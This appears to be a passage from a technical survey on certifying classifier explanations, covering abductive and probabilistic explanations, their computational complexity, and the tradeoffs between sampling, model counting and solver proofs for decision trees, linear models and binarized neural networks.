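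When φ ties features together, weighting each one separately can count the same information more than once. Suppose 80% of clients have no earlier contact, and a user gives each of the three contact features a weight of 0.8 for "no contact" and 0.2 for "contact". Under the bank's rules, all three always have the same contact status, so the weights multiply to 0.512 and 0.008. Clients with no earlier contact then make up 98.5% of the total instead of 80%. The user should put the weights on one of the three features and leave the others at 1.

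Weights can also cause problems for samplers that use random parity constraints. With just twelve independent features weighted 4 to 1, the heaviest input is about 17 million times as heavy as the lightest. WAPS avoids this problem if φ can be compiled. Choosing the weights is a larger problem. Simple weights treat the features as independent except where φ forbids a combination. Boolean formulas can express much richer distributions, but someone has to estimate those from data, and ε and δ don't cover errors in that estimate.

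### Learning what realistic inputs look like

One can extract rules from data instead of asking an expert for them. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* treats each feature value in turn as a class to predict. A solver then searches for short if-then rules that predict this value without error on the training data. On census data, this gives rules such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married". The method also reports which rules an explanation relied on, so a person can reject the bad ones.

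Some of the rules will be false, because a rule can hold throughout a data set by accident. In the paper's six-row example, both people with a master's degree are women, so "if the education is a master's degree, then the sex is female" has no exceptions. Even a rule that holds in 300 randomly chosen matching records could fail for 1% of the people who match its condition, at δ = 0.05, and a search through thousands of candidate rules will find some that hold only by luck. Every false rule excludes real people from the certificate, as the bank's rule about administrative jobs does. The method can skip rules with little support in the data. Its developers do this mainly to save time, but it should also remove many accidental rules.

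Another approach is to train a separate classifier to recognise realistic inputs. Amir, Bassan and Katz call this classifier a context indicator in *Hard to Explain* (2024), and their definitions count only the inputs it accepts. They point out that recognising realistic inputs can be much harder than the original task. A small decision tree may be enough to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, but separating pictures of these digits from all other images may take a deep generative network, and even that will only approximate the boundary.

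Small errors in a context indicator can make a uniform count unreliable. Suppose again that one combination in a million is realistic, and that the indicator accepts every realistic input and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the others. Out of a billion combinations, it accepts 1,000 realistic inputs and about a million unrealistic ones, so the score depends almost entirely on the unrealistic ones. To be useful here, an indicator needs a false-acceptance rate well below the share of realistic inputs. That requires far more accuracy than Slack and colleagues' detector needed to fool LIME.

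Generating realistic inputs directly avoids this problem. *POMELO* (Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger) extends LIME with a generative model that produces whole inputs resembling the data. The usual sample-size formulas apply to independent draws from such a model, so neither φ nor a uniform sampler is needed. However, the guarantee then covers the model's own distribution. If the model rarely produces clients from a small group, the score will barely reflect how the classifier treats them.

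## Why not demand an explanation that never fails?

If an explanation has no exceptions at all, nobody has to decide how much each input counts. Its precision is 100% under a uniform count, under weights, and among real clients, as long as the input constraint φ allows all of them. Abductive explanations meet this standard. Take an input x that the classifier puts in class c, and a set S of its features. S never fails if

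for every allowed input z: if z has the same values as x on S, then z gets class c.

S is an abductive explanation in the strict sense if S never fails but every proper subset of S fails for at least one input.

### Dropping features one at a time

Adding a feature to S leaves fewer matching inputs, so it can't create an exception, and removing a feature can't eliminate one. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* describes a simple search that relies on this. The search starts with all the features of x, which together match only x, and tries to drop each in turn. A solver looks for an allowed input that matches x on the remaining features but gets a different class. If the solver proves that none exists, the search drops the feature permanently; otherwise it keeps the feature. One pass is enough, because a feature that was needed once is still needed after later removals. With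 m features, the search takes m solver calls.

Suppose the loan classifier, which approves anyone with at least two of three good signs (a job, a home and no earlier default), approves an applicant who has all three and is not a student. The search tries removing each of these facts in turn. It removes the job, because owning a home and having no default still guarantee approval. It keeps the home, because the solver finds that an unemployed applicant with no home and no default would be rejected. It removes student status, which the classifier ignores, and keeps the absence of a default, because a home alone is not enough. The explanation is "owns a home and has not defaulted". In a different order, the search could have returned "has a job and owns a home" or "has a job and has not defaulted".

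Together, the three explanations also show what it would take to reverse the decision. Any explanation left intact would still force approval, so a change that leads to a refusal must alter at least one feature in each of them. Here, the applicant would have to lose at least two of the three good signs. A rule with 95% precision doesn't support this inference, because an applicant can keep meeting all its conditions and still be refused.

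*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* goes further and argues that if an explanation fits both an approved and a refused application, it gives no insight into why the bank refused one of them. That is too strong for a rule that fits 98 approvals and two refusals, because the rule still describes most of what the classifier does. But either of the two people refused could fairly make this complaint.

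### The price is length

The usual objection to abductive explanations is that they are too long to read. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) gives an extreme example. A linear classifier has 1,000 yes-or-no features. The first has weight 1,000 and the others have weight 1 each. The classifier accepts an input if the weights of the features present total at least 1,250. For the input with every feature present, an explanation that never fails needs 251 features, the first and any 250 of the others. But a random input with the first feature will have about 500 of the other 999, and it needs only 250 to be accepted. By Hoeffding's inequality, an explanation that lists only the first feature fails on fewer than one in 10⁵⁴ of the inputs it matches.

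The natural reply is to relax "always" to "with probability at least τ". Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, call S a relevant set if

Pr[ z gets class c | z has the same values as x on S ] ≥ τ

where all features are independent and uniformly distributed. (They write δ for the threshold.) The probability is the precision of S. As Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2021) observe in *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets*, relevant sets connect Anchor's rules with explanations that never fail. Anchor uses the same kind of threshold but its own distribution, and setting τ = 1 restores the strict standard.

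A probabilistic abductive explanation is a relevant set that stops being relevant if any feature is removed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* gives the example of a decision tree over three features. For one input, an explanation that never fails needs two of the features, but fixing only one of those two still gives the same prediction for 15 of the 16 matching inputs, so the other is unnecessary at τ = 0.93.

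### Why greedy search can go wrong

The one-pass search also works with a threshold, at least roughly. At each step it computes the precision of the remaining conditions instead of looking for a single exception. In another example from the same paper, a naive Bayes classifier predicts whether a radio listener is young from whether they like each of five stations. For one listener, the answers about stations 1, 2 and 5 force the prediction. With τ = 0.85, the search keeps station 1 because dropping it would lower the precision to 75%. It then drops station 2, which leaves the precision at 87.5%. Dropping station 5 as well would lower it to 56%, so the final explanation consists of the answers about stations 1 and 5.

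The difficulty is that dropping a condition can raise the precision. Suppose the loan classifier approves an employed home owner who once defaulted. The rule "employed and has defaulted" has a precision of 50%, since the classifier approves such people only if they own a home. Dropping the default leaves the rule "employed", which has a precision of 75%. The precision rises because the default counted against approval.

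Greedy search handles that case well because it drops the default when it reaches it. It fails when two or more conditions have to be dropped together. For example, suppose a classifier with three yes-or-no features refuses an input if exactly two are true and approves all others. For the input with all three true, the full set of conditions has a precision of 100%. Dropping any one lowers it to 50%, so at τ = 0.6 the search keeps all three. But the empty explanation, which has no conditions, has a precision of 5/8, or 62.5%, because the classifier approves five of the eight inputs. The set the search returns is only locally minimal, meaning that no single condition can be dropped without precision falling below τ.

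This seems to be rare in practice. For seven decision trees, at least 96% of the sets that greedy search found contained no smaller relevant set, whatever the data set and threshold. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that it can't happen for linear classifiers if the features are independent.

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* proves that, for any representation in which fixing a feature is easy, greedy search takes polynomial time exactly when counting does. Fast counting makes the search fast because the search relies on counting. The converse holds because checking whether the empty explanation reaches a threshold, and then adjusting the threshold, reveals how many inputs the classifier accepts. Decision diagrams and d-DNNF circuits both allow fast counting, so greedy search is fast for any classifier compiled into either form.

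### How much shorter do explanations get?

The experiments in the same paper covered decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and decision diagrams. The table gives average numbers of features for some of the data sets:

| Classifier | Data set | Never fails | Precision at least 95% | Precision at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Decision tree | adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
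| Decision tree | letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Naive Bayes | mushroom | 10.7 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| Naive Bayes | adult | 6.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Decision diagram | lending | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| Decision diagram | tic-tac-toe | 7.7 | 7.5 | 7.3 |

For trees and diagrams, a solver found the shortest explanations. For naive Bayes, the researchers used greedy search and shortened only explanations with more than seven features.

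Allowing exceptions halves the length of explanations on spambase and mushroom but hardly changes it on letter, lending or tic-tac-toe. In tic-tac-toe, a reader who accepts a 10% failure rate still has to look at seven of the nine squares. So allowing exceptions solves the length problem for only some classifiers, and one has to compute the explanations with and without exceptions to find out which.

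A low average can also hide many long explanations. One naive Bayes classifier for chess endgames uses 37 features, and explanations that never fail contained 12.1 of them on average. Greedy search cut the average to 5.9 at a threshold of 98%, but only 64% of those explanations had seven features or fewer, and lowering the threshold to 90% didn't increase that share.

On a laptop, greedy search averaged 0.01 seconds or less for trees and under two seconds for the other classifiers. Finding the shortest explanation took longer, with averages reaching 18 seconds for a tree with 3,261 nodes and about 25 seconds for a diagram with 1,103 nodes.

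### Checking an explanation and finding one

These classifiers were chosen because they are easy to count. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared decision trees, linear classifiers and ordinary neural networks. The first three rows of the table are theirs, and the last comes from later work that Subercaseaux and colleagues summarise or extend:

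| Task | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that an explanation never fails | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Compute its exact precision | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Find the shortest explanation that never fails | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find the shortest with precision at least τ | NP-hard | #P-hard | NP^PP-hard |

"Fast" means that the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the classifier.

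For a tree, choosing among the 2ᵈ subsets of the d features is harder than computing the precision.

For linear classifiers, by contrast, it is easy to check that an explanation never fails but hard to compute its exact precision. The check needs only one input, with every free feature set to its least favourable value. If the prediction holds there, it holds for every other input the explanation covers. The shortest explanation that never fails can be found by ranking the features by how much they help the prediction and adding them in that order until the worst case passes. Computing the exact precision requires counting how many combinations of weights stay below a limit, which is #P-complete. The count is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, and there is also a fast approximation with a guaranteed relative error.

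Neural networks can represent any Boolean formula, so these problems are at least as hard for networks as for formulas. A problem is in coNP if a "no" answer has a proof that is quick to check. Here, a single matching input that gets a different class is such a proof. Σ₂ᵖ is one level higher. Its problems have the form "is there a set of features such that every matching input gets the predicted class?", so even after guessing the right set, checking it is still a coNP problem.

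NP^PP replaces "every" with a count. PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula, and NP^PP contains the problems one could solve by guessing a set if such a question could then be answered instantly. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) notes that researchers assume NP^PP is much harder than either NP or PP.

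Allowing occasional failures makes explanations shorter but makes the exact problem harder. By Toda's theorem, a polynomial-time algorithm with access to a counting oracle can solve any problem in Σ₂ᵖ. In the worst case, finding a network's shortest explanation with 95% precision is therefore at least as hard as finding the shortest one that never fails.

### What if the threshold is approximate?

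Much of that hardness comes from insisting on an exact threshold. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that the difference between a precision of 95% and one slightly below it doesn't matter in practice. In their relaxed version of the problem, an algorithm must answer "yes" if the precision is at least τ and "no" if it is below τ − γ, and may give either answer in between. Random sampling can then settle the check, as it does in CLIME's threshold test, but this shortcut isn't available for the strict standard.

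Finding a short explanation still requires searching among sets of features, and Wäldchen and colleagues prove that even getting close to the shortest length is intractable in general. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a length within a factor d^(1−α) of the shortest, for any α above zero. Returning all d features is always within a factor of d, so the theorem leaves almost no room to improve on that guarantee.

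Their proof builds a classifier that outputs 1 if a Boolean formula is true or if every feature in a long separate list is true. If the formula has a solution, fixing comparatively few features makes it true with high probability. If it has none, an explanation has to fix nearly the whole list. A method that could reliably tell these cases apart would solve SAT. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (Kozachinskiy, 2023) extends the hardness result to decision trees.

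These theorems are about rules of arbitrary length, though, and a reader who can handle only three conditions doesn't need a method that works for fifty. Suppose an input has 100 yes-or-no features and φ allows every combination. The input satisfies 166,751 rules with at most three conditions. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3,143 matching samples per rule are enough to estimate all their precisions to within five percentage points, with at most a 5% chance that any estimate is off by more. The rules can share samples, and each rule matches at least an eighth of all inputs, so one pool of 30,000 random inputs is enough for all of them.

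A fourth condition raises the number of rules to about 4.1 million, and each further condition multiplies it. Koriche and colleagues cite a result suggesting that no general method can avoid this growth, even when it only has to find explanations that never fail for a restricted type of network. But if no rule with three or four conditions reaches the threshold, the user knows that the prediction has no explanation of the desired length.

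If an explanation of a neural network must never fail, the practical way to find one is with a neural-network verifier. This is slow, as the image tests in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* showed.

### Linear classifiers

Subercaseaux and colleagues found the first class of classifiers for which near-shortest probabilistic explanations are provably easy to compute. Their method scores each feature by the size of its weight, with a plus sign if the feature's value helps the prediction and a minus sign if it hurts. In one example, five features score 5, 3, 2, −1 and −1. With no features fixed, the precision is 1/4. Fixing the top three one at a time, highest first, raises it to 1/2, then 7/8, then 1. Under the uniform distribution, the best explanation with k features always consists of the k with the highest scores, so only the size of k remains to be found.

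The method finds k by binary search, estimating the precision from random samples at each step. The estimate can cause a wrong step only if the true precision is very close to the threshold. To make this unlikely, the method replaces τ with a threshold drawn at random from the range τ − ε to τ + ε. The result is the shortest explanation for that random threshold, except with a small probability. A bank that has promised 95% can set τ slightly higher so that the whole range lies above 95%.

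However, Subercaseaux and colleagues also prove that a tiny increase in the threshold can multiply the length of the shortest explanation by almost √d. The shortest explanation at a threshold of 94.9% may therefore be far shorter than the one at 95.1%, and which one the user sees depends on the random draw.

The method also takes a lot of computation when the settings are strict. With 500 features, ε = 0.1 and a failure parameter of 0.01, the paper's formula requires more than a hundred million samples at each of about nine steps. The method covers only yes-or-no features that are equally likely to be true or false, and the ranking by score no longer works if some features are more common than others.

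### Explanations with weights

Koriche and colleagues replace the set of conditions with a short list of weights. In their motivating example, a model assigns a loan applicant an interest rate of 8%. Naming only the debt ratio and the credit history wouldn't show whether each raised or lowered the rate. In a weighted explanation, the low debt ratio subtracts three percentage points and the short credit history adds eleven.

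They write features as +1 or −1 and require the weights w to satisfy w · x = f(x), so the explanation always matches the classifier's output on the input x being explained. The explanation applies to every input z with w · z = w · x. This includes all inputs that share the listed features with x, and often others whose differences from x on those features cancel out in the sum. The relevance error is the average of (f(z) − f(x))²/4 over these inputs. For a classifier with outputs +1 and −1, this is the share of them that the classifier puts in a different class from x.

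Finding the best weights is NP^PP-hard for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the fidelity error, the average of (w · z − f(z))²/4 over all inputs, and prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error

where k is the number of nonzero weights and σ controls how closely the random inputs cluster around x.

The bound follows from comparing the two errors on the inputs to which the explanation applies. On those inputs, w · z equals f(x), so the two errors are the same. Averaging over only those inputs, instead of all inputs, can increase the error by a factor of at most one divided by their probability. A random input shares all k listed features with x with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ, so the explanation applies at least that often.

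The bound is useful only near x. With σ = 3, each feature differs from x about 5% of the time, and for five weights the factor is about 1.28. With σ = 0, which gives the uniform distribution, the factor is 32, so a fidelity error of 3% guarantees almost nothing. In tests, the new explanations had consistently lower relevance error than LIME's. An exact solver could prove its weights optimal for the samples within seconds on small and medium data sets, but not on the largest ones.

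### Only realistic inputs

The definition of an abductive explanation at the start of this section includes φ, since it covers only allowed inputs. Tightening φ can remove exceptions but cannot add any, so an explanation that never failed before still never fails. If an explanation does have exceptions, however, tightening φ can lower its precision.

A tighter φ can also change which explanations are minimal, and the new ones can include features that the classifier ignores. Suppose students can neither own homes nor have defaulted. For an employed student, "employed and a student" is then a minimal abductive explanation of approval. The classifier ignores student status, but being a student guarantees a clean record, which together with the job is enough for approval.

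Constraints also affect how hard explanations are to compute. Amir and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier on the inputs a context indicator accepts as realistic is at least as hard as explaining the indicator itself. Their proof uses a trivial classifier that puts x in one class and everything else in the other. Every other input the indicator accepts is then an exception, so whether an explanation ever fails depends only on the indicator.

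If the indicator is a neural network, counting the exceptions to an explanation of a decision tree's prediction goes from fast to #P-complete, and finding the shortest explanation that never fails goes from NP-complete to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For linear classifiers, finding that shortest explanation goes from fast to Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even with a linear indicator, finding the smallest change that reverses a linear classifier's prediction goes from fast to NP-complete.

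The problem is easier when the classifier and the indicator are both trees, because one can attach a copy of one tree to every leaf of the other. A classifier with 50 leaves and an indicator with 20 make a combined tree with at most 1,000 leaves, and computations that are fast on a tree stay fast. A bank whose rules for valid records fit in a small tree can therefore enforce them with little computation, whereas using a deep network to recognise realistic clients would make even a simple classifier as hard to explain as the network.

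## What is traded between scalability, generality and rigour?

A user can check an explanation with a few hundred queries or with a proof that covers every allowed input. The table below compares five methods, two of which come from general tools for verifying neural networks that can also check explanations. NPAQ, by Baluta and colleagues, encodes a binarized network as a formula and counts its solutions with ApproxMC. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents PROVERO, which uses only queries to the network to decide whether a property holds for less than a given share of inputs.

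| Method | Access needed | Classifiers covered | Guarantee | What drives the cost | Largest case reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc sampling (LIME, Anchor) | queries | any | none for LIME; Anchor's covers only its own sampling distribution | number of queries | traffic-sign images, about a second each (Anchor) |
| Sampling with a proven bound (CLIME, PROVERO) | queries | any | an estimate within ε, or a correct answer about a threshold, except with probability δ | difficulty of sampling from φ; rarity of the event | large image networks, within an hour (PROVERO) |
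| Approximate counting (NPAQ) | all internals | those with a count-preserving formula, such as binarized networks and random forests | within a factor of 1 + ε for each count, except with probability δ | size and depth of the network; 1/ε² | a network with 51,410 parameters |
| Exact counting | all internals | decision trees, naive Bayes, and anything that compiles into a manageable circuit | no error | size of the compiled form | a tree with 3,261 nodes |
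| Proof by a solver | all internals | trees, forests, boosted trees, neural networks | no exceptions, but no percentage if there are some | number and difficulty of solver calls | a traffic-sign network, nearly three hours per explanation |

Many users can't use counting or proof because both require access to the classifier's internals. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* points out that some classifiers, such as kernel-based support vector machines, are hard to encode, and that access is a major hurdle when a classifier contains sensitive data. An outside auditor may well be allowed only to send queries.

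Exact counting is also much harder when the features are real numbers, because it requires computing volumes. Zhang and colleagues describe a standard method that is very efficient at around ten dimensions but can quickly run out of memory with slightly more. According to Shrotri and colleagues, one early tool that encoded classifiers in real arithmetic could handle neural networks with only one hidden layer of three neurons.

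Ad hoc sampling doesn't always give worse explanations. Koriche and colleagues compared LIME's surrogates with surrogates fitted by an exact solver on four classification data sets. The average fidelity errors were within about 0.01 of each other, and LIME's was lower on two of them. LIME had an easier task, though, because its surrogates don't have to match the classifier on the input being explained.

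### Running the network forwards

Shrotri and colleagues tested CLIME's certification procedure against ApproxMC on 150 formulas from the 2019 audit of Anchor. Each formula encodes a small binarized network and one of Anchor's rules. CLIME was faster on every formula, with a geometric mean speedup of 7.5 times. This advantage persisted at tighter tolerances and smaller failure probabilities.

A sampler has an advantage here because it only has to run the network forwards, which takes roughly one addition per weight for each input. ApproxMC's solver has to search for inputs that lead to the predicted class and also satisfy random parity constraints, and the search involves tens of thousands of variables for the neurons and their running totals. CLIME needs a solver only to find inputs that satisfy φ and match the rule. In the 2019 audit, every combination of feature values was possible, so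 no solver was needed to find them.

The figure of 7.5 is hard to generalise from because the paper's main text doesn't specify whether CLIME sampled from the rule alone or from the whole formula, including the network. If it sampled from the whole formula, its sampler would have done much of the same work as ApproxMC, and a purely black-box check should be even faster, since a few thousand queries to a network of this size take a fraction of a second.

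Shrotri and colleagues also describe the two guarantees as the same, which is nearly true for small ε. But at ε = 0.8, ApproxMC's estimate can be up to 44% too low, and CLIME's up to 80%.

Sampling mostly moves the difficulty from the network to φ. This is a very good trade when φ is a few dozen rules about bank clients, but it may not be when φ is a huge formula, because drawing a single sample can then take minutes.

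### How far does counting scale?

Baluta and colleagues tested NPAQ on 84 binarized networks with between 6,280 and 51,410 parameters. They wrote 1,056 formulas about these networks and gave each one up to 24 hours on one processor core with 4 GB of memory. NPAQ solved 1,025 of them (97.1%), most within 12 hours. Counting took nearly all the time. Encoding a network never took more than about a minute, even though the longest formulas had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

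Depth seems to matter a lot for scalability. Of the 31 formulas that timed out, 27 came from the largest network, which has three hidden layers of 200, 100 and 100 neurons. Image networks in common use have tens of millions of parameters and far more layers, and their weights aren't limited to −1 and +1.

More accurate counts also take much longer. For three formulas about a network trained on census data, lowering ε from 0.8 to 0.1 made counting about 16 times slower. This is close to the expected slowdown, because ApproxMC has to list 18 times as many solutions per cell. Also lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.01 raised the time for one formula from 3.1 hours to 14.7, and another formula didn't finish within a day.

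Counting failed most often where running the network on every input would have given an exact answer. Of the 31 timeouts, 26 were on questions about how many altered versions of a handwritten digit change the network's answer. Each image has at most about 75 million altered versions. Running the largest network on all of them would take about 4 × 10¹² additions, or under seven minutes on a core that does ten billion a second.

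### When are failures too rare to sample?

Baluta and colleagues' main argument for counting over sampling is that rare events take many samples to measure. To estimate a rate p to within a given relative error, a sampler needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p, whereas NPAQ's running time didn't depend noticeably on the number of solutions. They also give a theoretical reason why sampling can't always work. If a modest number of samples were enough to estimate every count to within a fixed factor, one could use them to tell formulas with a single solution from formulas with none, and so solve problems in NP efficiently with randomised algorithms.

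This argument has little force against certificates of fidelity or precision. An explanation worth certifying agrees with the classifier on most inputs, so agreement is common and a few hundred samples can be enough. The argument applies only if the user wants to know the failure rate itself to within some factor, for example to tell a rule that fails on one input in a thousand from one that fails on one in a million.

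Counting is faster than sampling only when failures are very rare. At ε = 0.8, which allows an estimate to be off by a factor of 1.8, NPAQ took between 16 and 20 minutes for each of the three census formulas. If a processor core can run a small network 100,000 times a second, it can draw 96 million samples in 16 minutes. Sampling until ten failures turn up is enough to estimate the failure rate to within the same factor, with less than a 10% chance that the estimate falls outside it. Sampling therefore keeps up until the failure rate drops to about one in ten million. A smaller ε hardly changes this break-even point, because the running time of both methods grows roughly with 1/ε².

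None of the rates in NPAQ's case studies came near that. On average, between 10% and 39% of the altered digits got a different class. Baluta and colleagues report a smallest share of 0.15% for trojan attacks, in which someone trains a network to give a chosen class whenever the input contains a certain pattern. For the three census formulas, the counts come to at least 0.1% of all inputs. Random sampling could have estimated each of these rates in about a second.

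For failures below the break-even point, though, choosing queries more cleverly cannot in general overcome the black-box approach's disadvantage. A classifier that agrees with the explanation everywhere and one that disagrees with it on a randomly placed share p of the inputs give identical answers until a query lands on an input where they differ. With n queries, the chance of this is at most np, so any method needs at least 0.95/p queries to detect the difference with 95% probability. Plain random sampling needs about 3/p, which is within a factor of about three of the best possible.

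Counting escapes this limit because it works from the classifier's formula instead of sampled queries. Suppose a loan classifier has a back door and approves anyone whose answers to thirty particular yes-or-no questions match a secret pattern. A rule that predicts "refuse" would then fail on about one input in a billion, and a sampler would need about three billion queries to have a good chance of finding a failure. A counter that could handle the classifier's formula would estimate the number of failures about as easily as if they were common. If the user only needs to know whether any exist, a SAT solver can determine that without counting. Counting therefore has the clearest advantage when the user has a formula for the classifier, failures are rarer than about one in ten million, and the number of them matters.

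### Other guarantees from queries alone

PROVERO uses sampling to test only whether a rate is above or below a threshold θ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns "yes" if the rate is at most θ and "no" if the rate is above θ + η, where η is a margin the user sets. For explanations, the rate would be the share of allowed inputs on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree.

The obvious approach is to estimate the rate and compare it with the threshold. Baluta and colleagues calculate that with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, this takes over 55 million samples, or more than 1,083 hours on a graphics processor for a 152-layer image network. The one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality gives the same guarantee with only 9.2 million samples, which would still take about 180 hours.

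PROVERO saves samples by adjusting the parameters of its statistical tests as it runs. The simple approach uses most of its samples to handle rates very close to the threshold. If the true rate is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.1, a rough test with a few hundred samples can show that the rate is above the threshold. Adjusting the tests let PROVERO produce results for large networks within an hour, including cases where tools that try to prove there are no exceptions were inconclusive.

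Without the margin η, a rate exactly at the threshold would never give a clear answer. Shrotri and colleagues say that an earlier sampling method for checking fairness may fail to stop on some inputs. Like PROVERO, that method returns only yes or no, whereas CLIME returns an estimate.

PROVERO makes few assumptions about the classifier, which can even give random outputs as long as one output doesn't affect the next. It does assume the user can draw independent samples from the space of interest. That is easy for small random changes to an image but may be hard when φ is complicated, so a certificate for constrained inputs would still need a sampler like CLIME's.

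Dhurandhar and colleagues ask for something stricter, a box around the input in which the explanation never scores below a threshold. Robustness, meaning that no small change to an input alters its class, is the special case in which the explanation is a constant. They fairly object that counting scales poorly and covers only certain models, but their own guarantee has a gap that matters in high dimensions. Their search tests a starting box and, if it finds no failure there, moves outwards without going back. With 20 features, a box half as wide has less than a millionth of the volume, so a thousand uniform samples from the starting box have only about a 0.1% chance of including any from the half-width box at its centre. The explanation could fail throughout that inner box, and the uniform version of the search would almost certainly miss it. Starting with a very small box reduces the risk.

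### Is a proof slower than an estimate?

One might expect the strictest guarantee to take the longest, but for classifiers that have a formula it is often the other way round. Izza and colleagues computed explanations that never fail and then shortened them by allowing some exceptions. They used random sampling to measure precision for random forests and ApproxMC for binarized networks that tell two handwritten digits apart. The table gives averages for some of their data sets, with times in seconds:

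| Classifier | Data set | Length, never fails | Time | Length, with exceptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | german | 12.3 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 5.40 |
| Random forest | ionosphere | 21.5 | 0.06 | 2.9 | 6.59 |
| Random forest | adult | 5.6 | 0.19 | 3.2 | 0.99 |
| Binarized network | digits 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 0.51 | 10.1 | 345 |
| Binarized network | digits 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 0.47 | 9.8 | 88 |

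The threshold was 95% for the forests and 99% for the networks. For the networks, finding an explanation with no exceptions took about half a second, while counting to shorten it took minutes. Counting reached a time limit on 11 of the 100 images of the digits 0 and 8. A solver can stop as soon as it has proved that no exception exists, and the proof may need only part of the network. The extra time produces shorter explanations, with three features instead of twelve or more on the german and ionosphere data.

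Izza and colleagues chose counting for the 99% threshold because ApproxMC's error bound is relative, and they consider sampling's absolute bound weaker. For very precise explanations, the two bounds are almost the same. If the true precision is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, both allow estimates from 0.980 to 1.000. In preliminary tests, they had also found that counting and sampling gave similar results for thresholds up to 97%.

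Sampling at 99% looks practical. Testing 29 pixels for removal one at a time takes about 35,000 samples per step to keep every estimate within one percentage point, with a total failure probability of 5%. That is about a million queries, which should take seconds or minutes for a small network. So counting probably made these experiments slower without making the explanations much more trustworthy.

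Proofs get slow as networks grow, partly because the usual search makes one solver call per feature. The Swiss university USI reports that an abductive explanation for a small neural network that predicts heart attacks took an average of 13 calls and 0.08 seconds. Another USI strategy needed only one call and 0.04 seconds, but its explanations averaged 51 terms instead of 8.

For images with hundreds of pixels, *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reduces the number of solver calls by testing features in batches. If the solver proves that a whole batch is irrelevant, the search drops it. Otherwise, the search splits the batch in half and tries again. If only ten of 1,000 pixels matter, testing them one at a time takes 1,000 calls, while repeated halving takes roughly ten calls per important pixel, or on the order of a hundred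 in total. However, the solver still has to analyse the entire network in each call.

### Networks too large to encode

Often, a very large network can be analysed only by querying it, even if the user has the weights. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* notes that when writing the classifier as a function is impractical, testing whether an explanation ever fails requires searching the whole feature space. To reduce the computation, it proposes using explanations that have no exceptions within a sample of inputs instead.

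Such an explanation can have low precision even if it has no exceptions in the sample. With 100 yes-or-no features and 10,000 random inputs, a search can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ sets of features to fix for any input being explained, and may pick one that has no exceptions only by chance. Allowing for all these sets, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.72% of all inputs match the chosen rule but are exceptions to it. If the rule matches half of all inputs, its precision is then at least 98.5%, but if it matches only 1% of them, the guaranteed precision is only 28%. Testing the finished rule on fresh inputs that match it avoids this problem.

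Limiting the rule's length in advance also helps, because it leaves far fewer rules to choose from. Koriche and colleagues do this in their constraint-programming method, and their rules were more precise than Anchor's in experiments.

If a large language model takes one second to classify a message, the 738 queries needed to measure a rule's precision to within five percentage points take about 12 minutes. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take 35 days unless many queries run at once. The number of samples doesn't depend on the network's size, so sampling can certify ordinary precision figures, though not extremely low failure rates, for networks thousands of times larger than any NPAQ has handled.

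It is less clear what the figures would mean, because the features have to be yes-or-no properties that a program can switch on and off. If each feature is the presence of a word, as in LIME, a 200-word message has 2²⁰⁰ versions, nearly all of which are missing between 70 and 130 words. A fidelity score over all versions mostly describes how the network handles fragments that nobody would send.

Requiring at least 190 of the words to remain makes the text more natural, but about 95% of the allowed versions then lack exactly ten words. The score would still give little information about other ways of writing the same message. Features such as "the customer asks for a refund" would be more useful to a reader, but deleting words can't reliably switch them on or off. Doing that would require a program that writes realistic messages with and without the request, and the certificate would then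 describe the messages this program tends to write.
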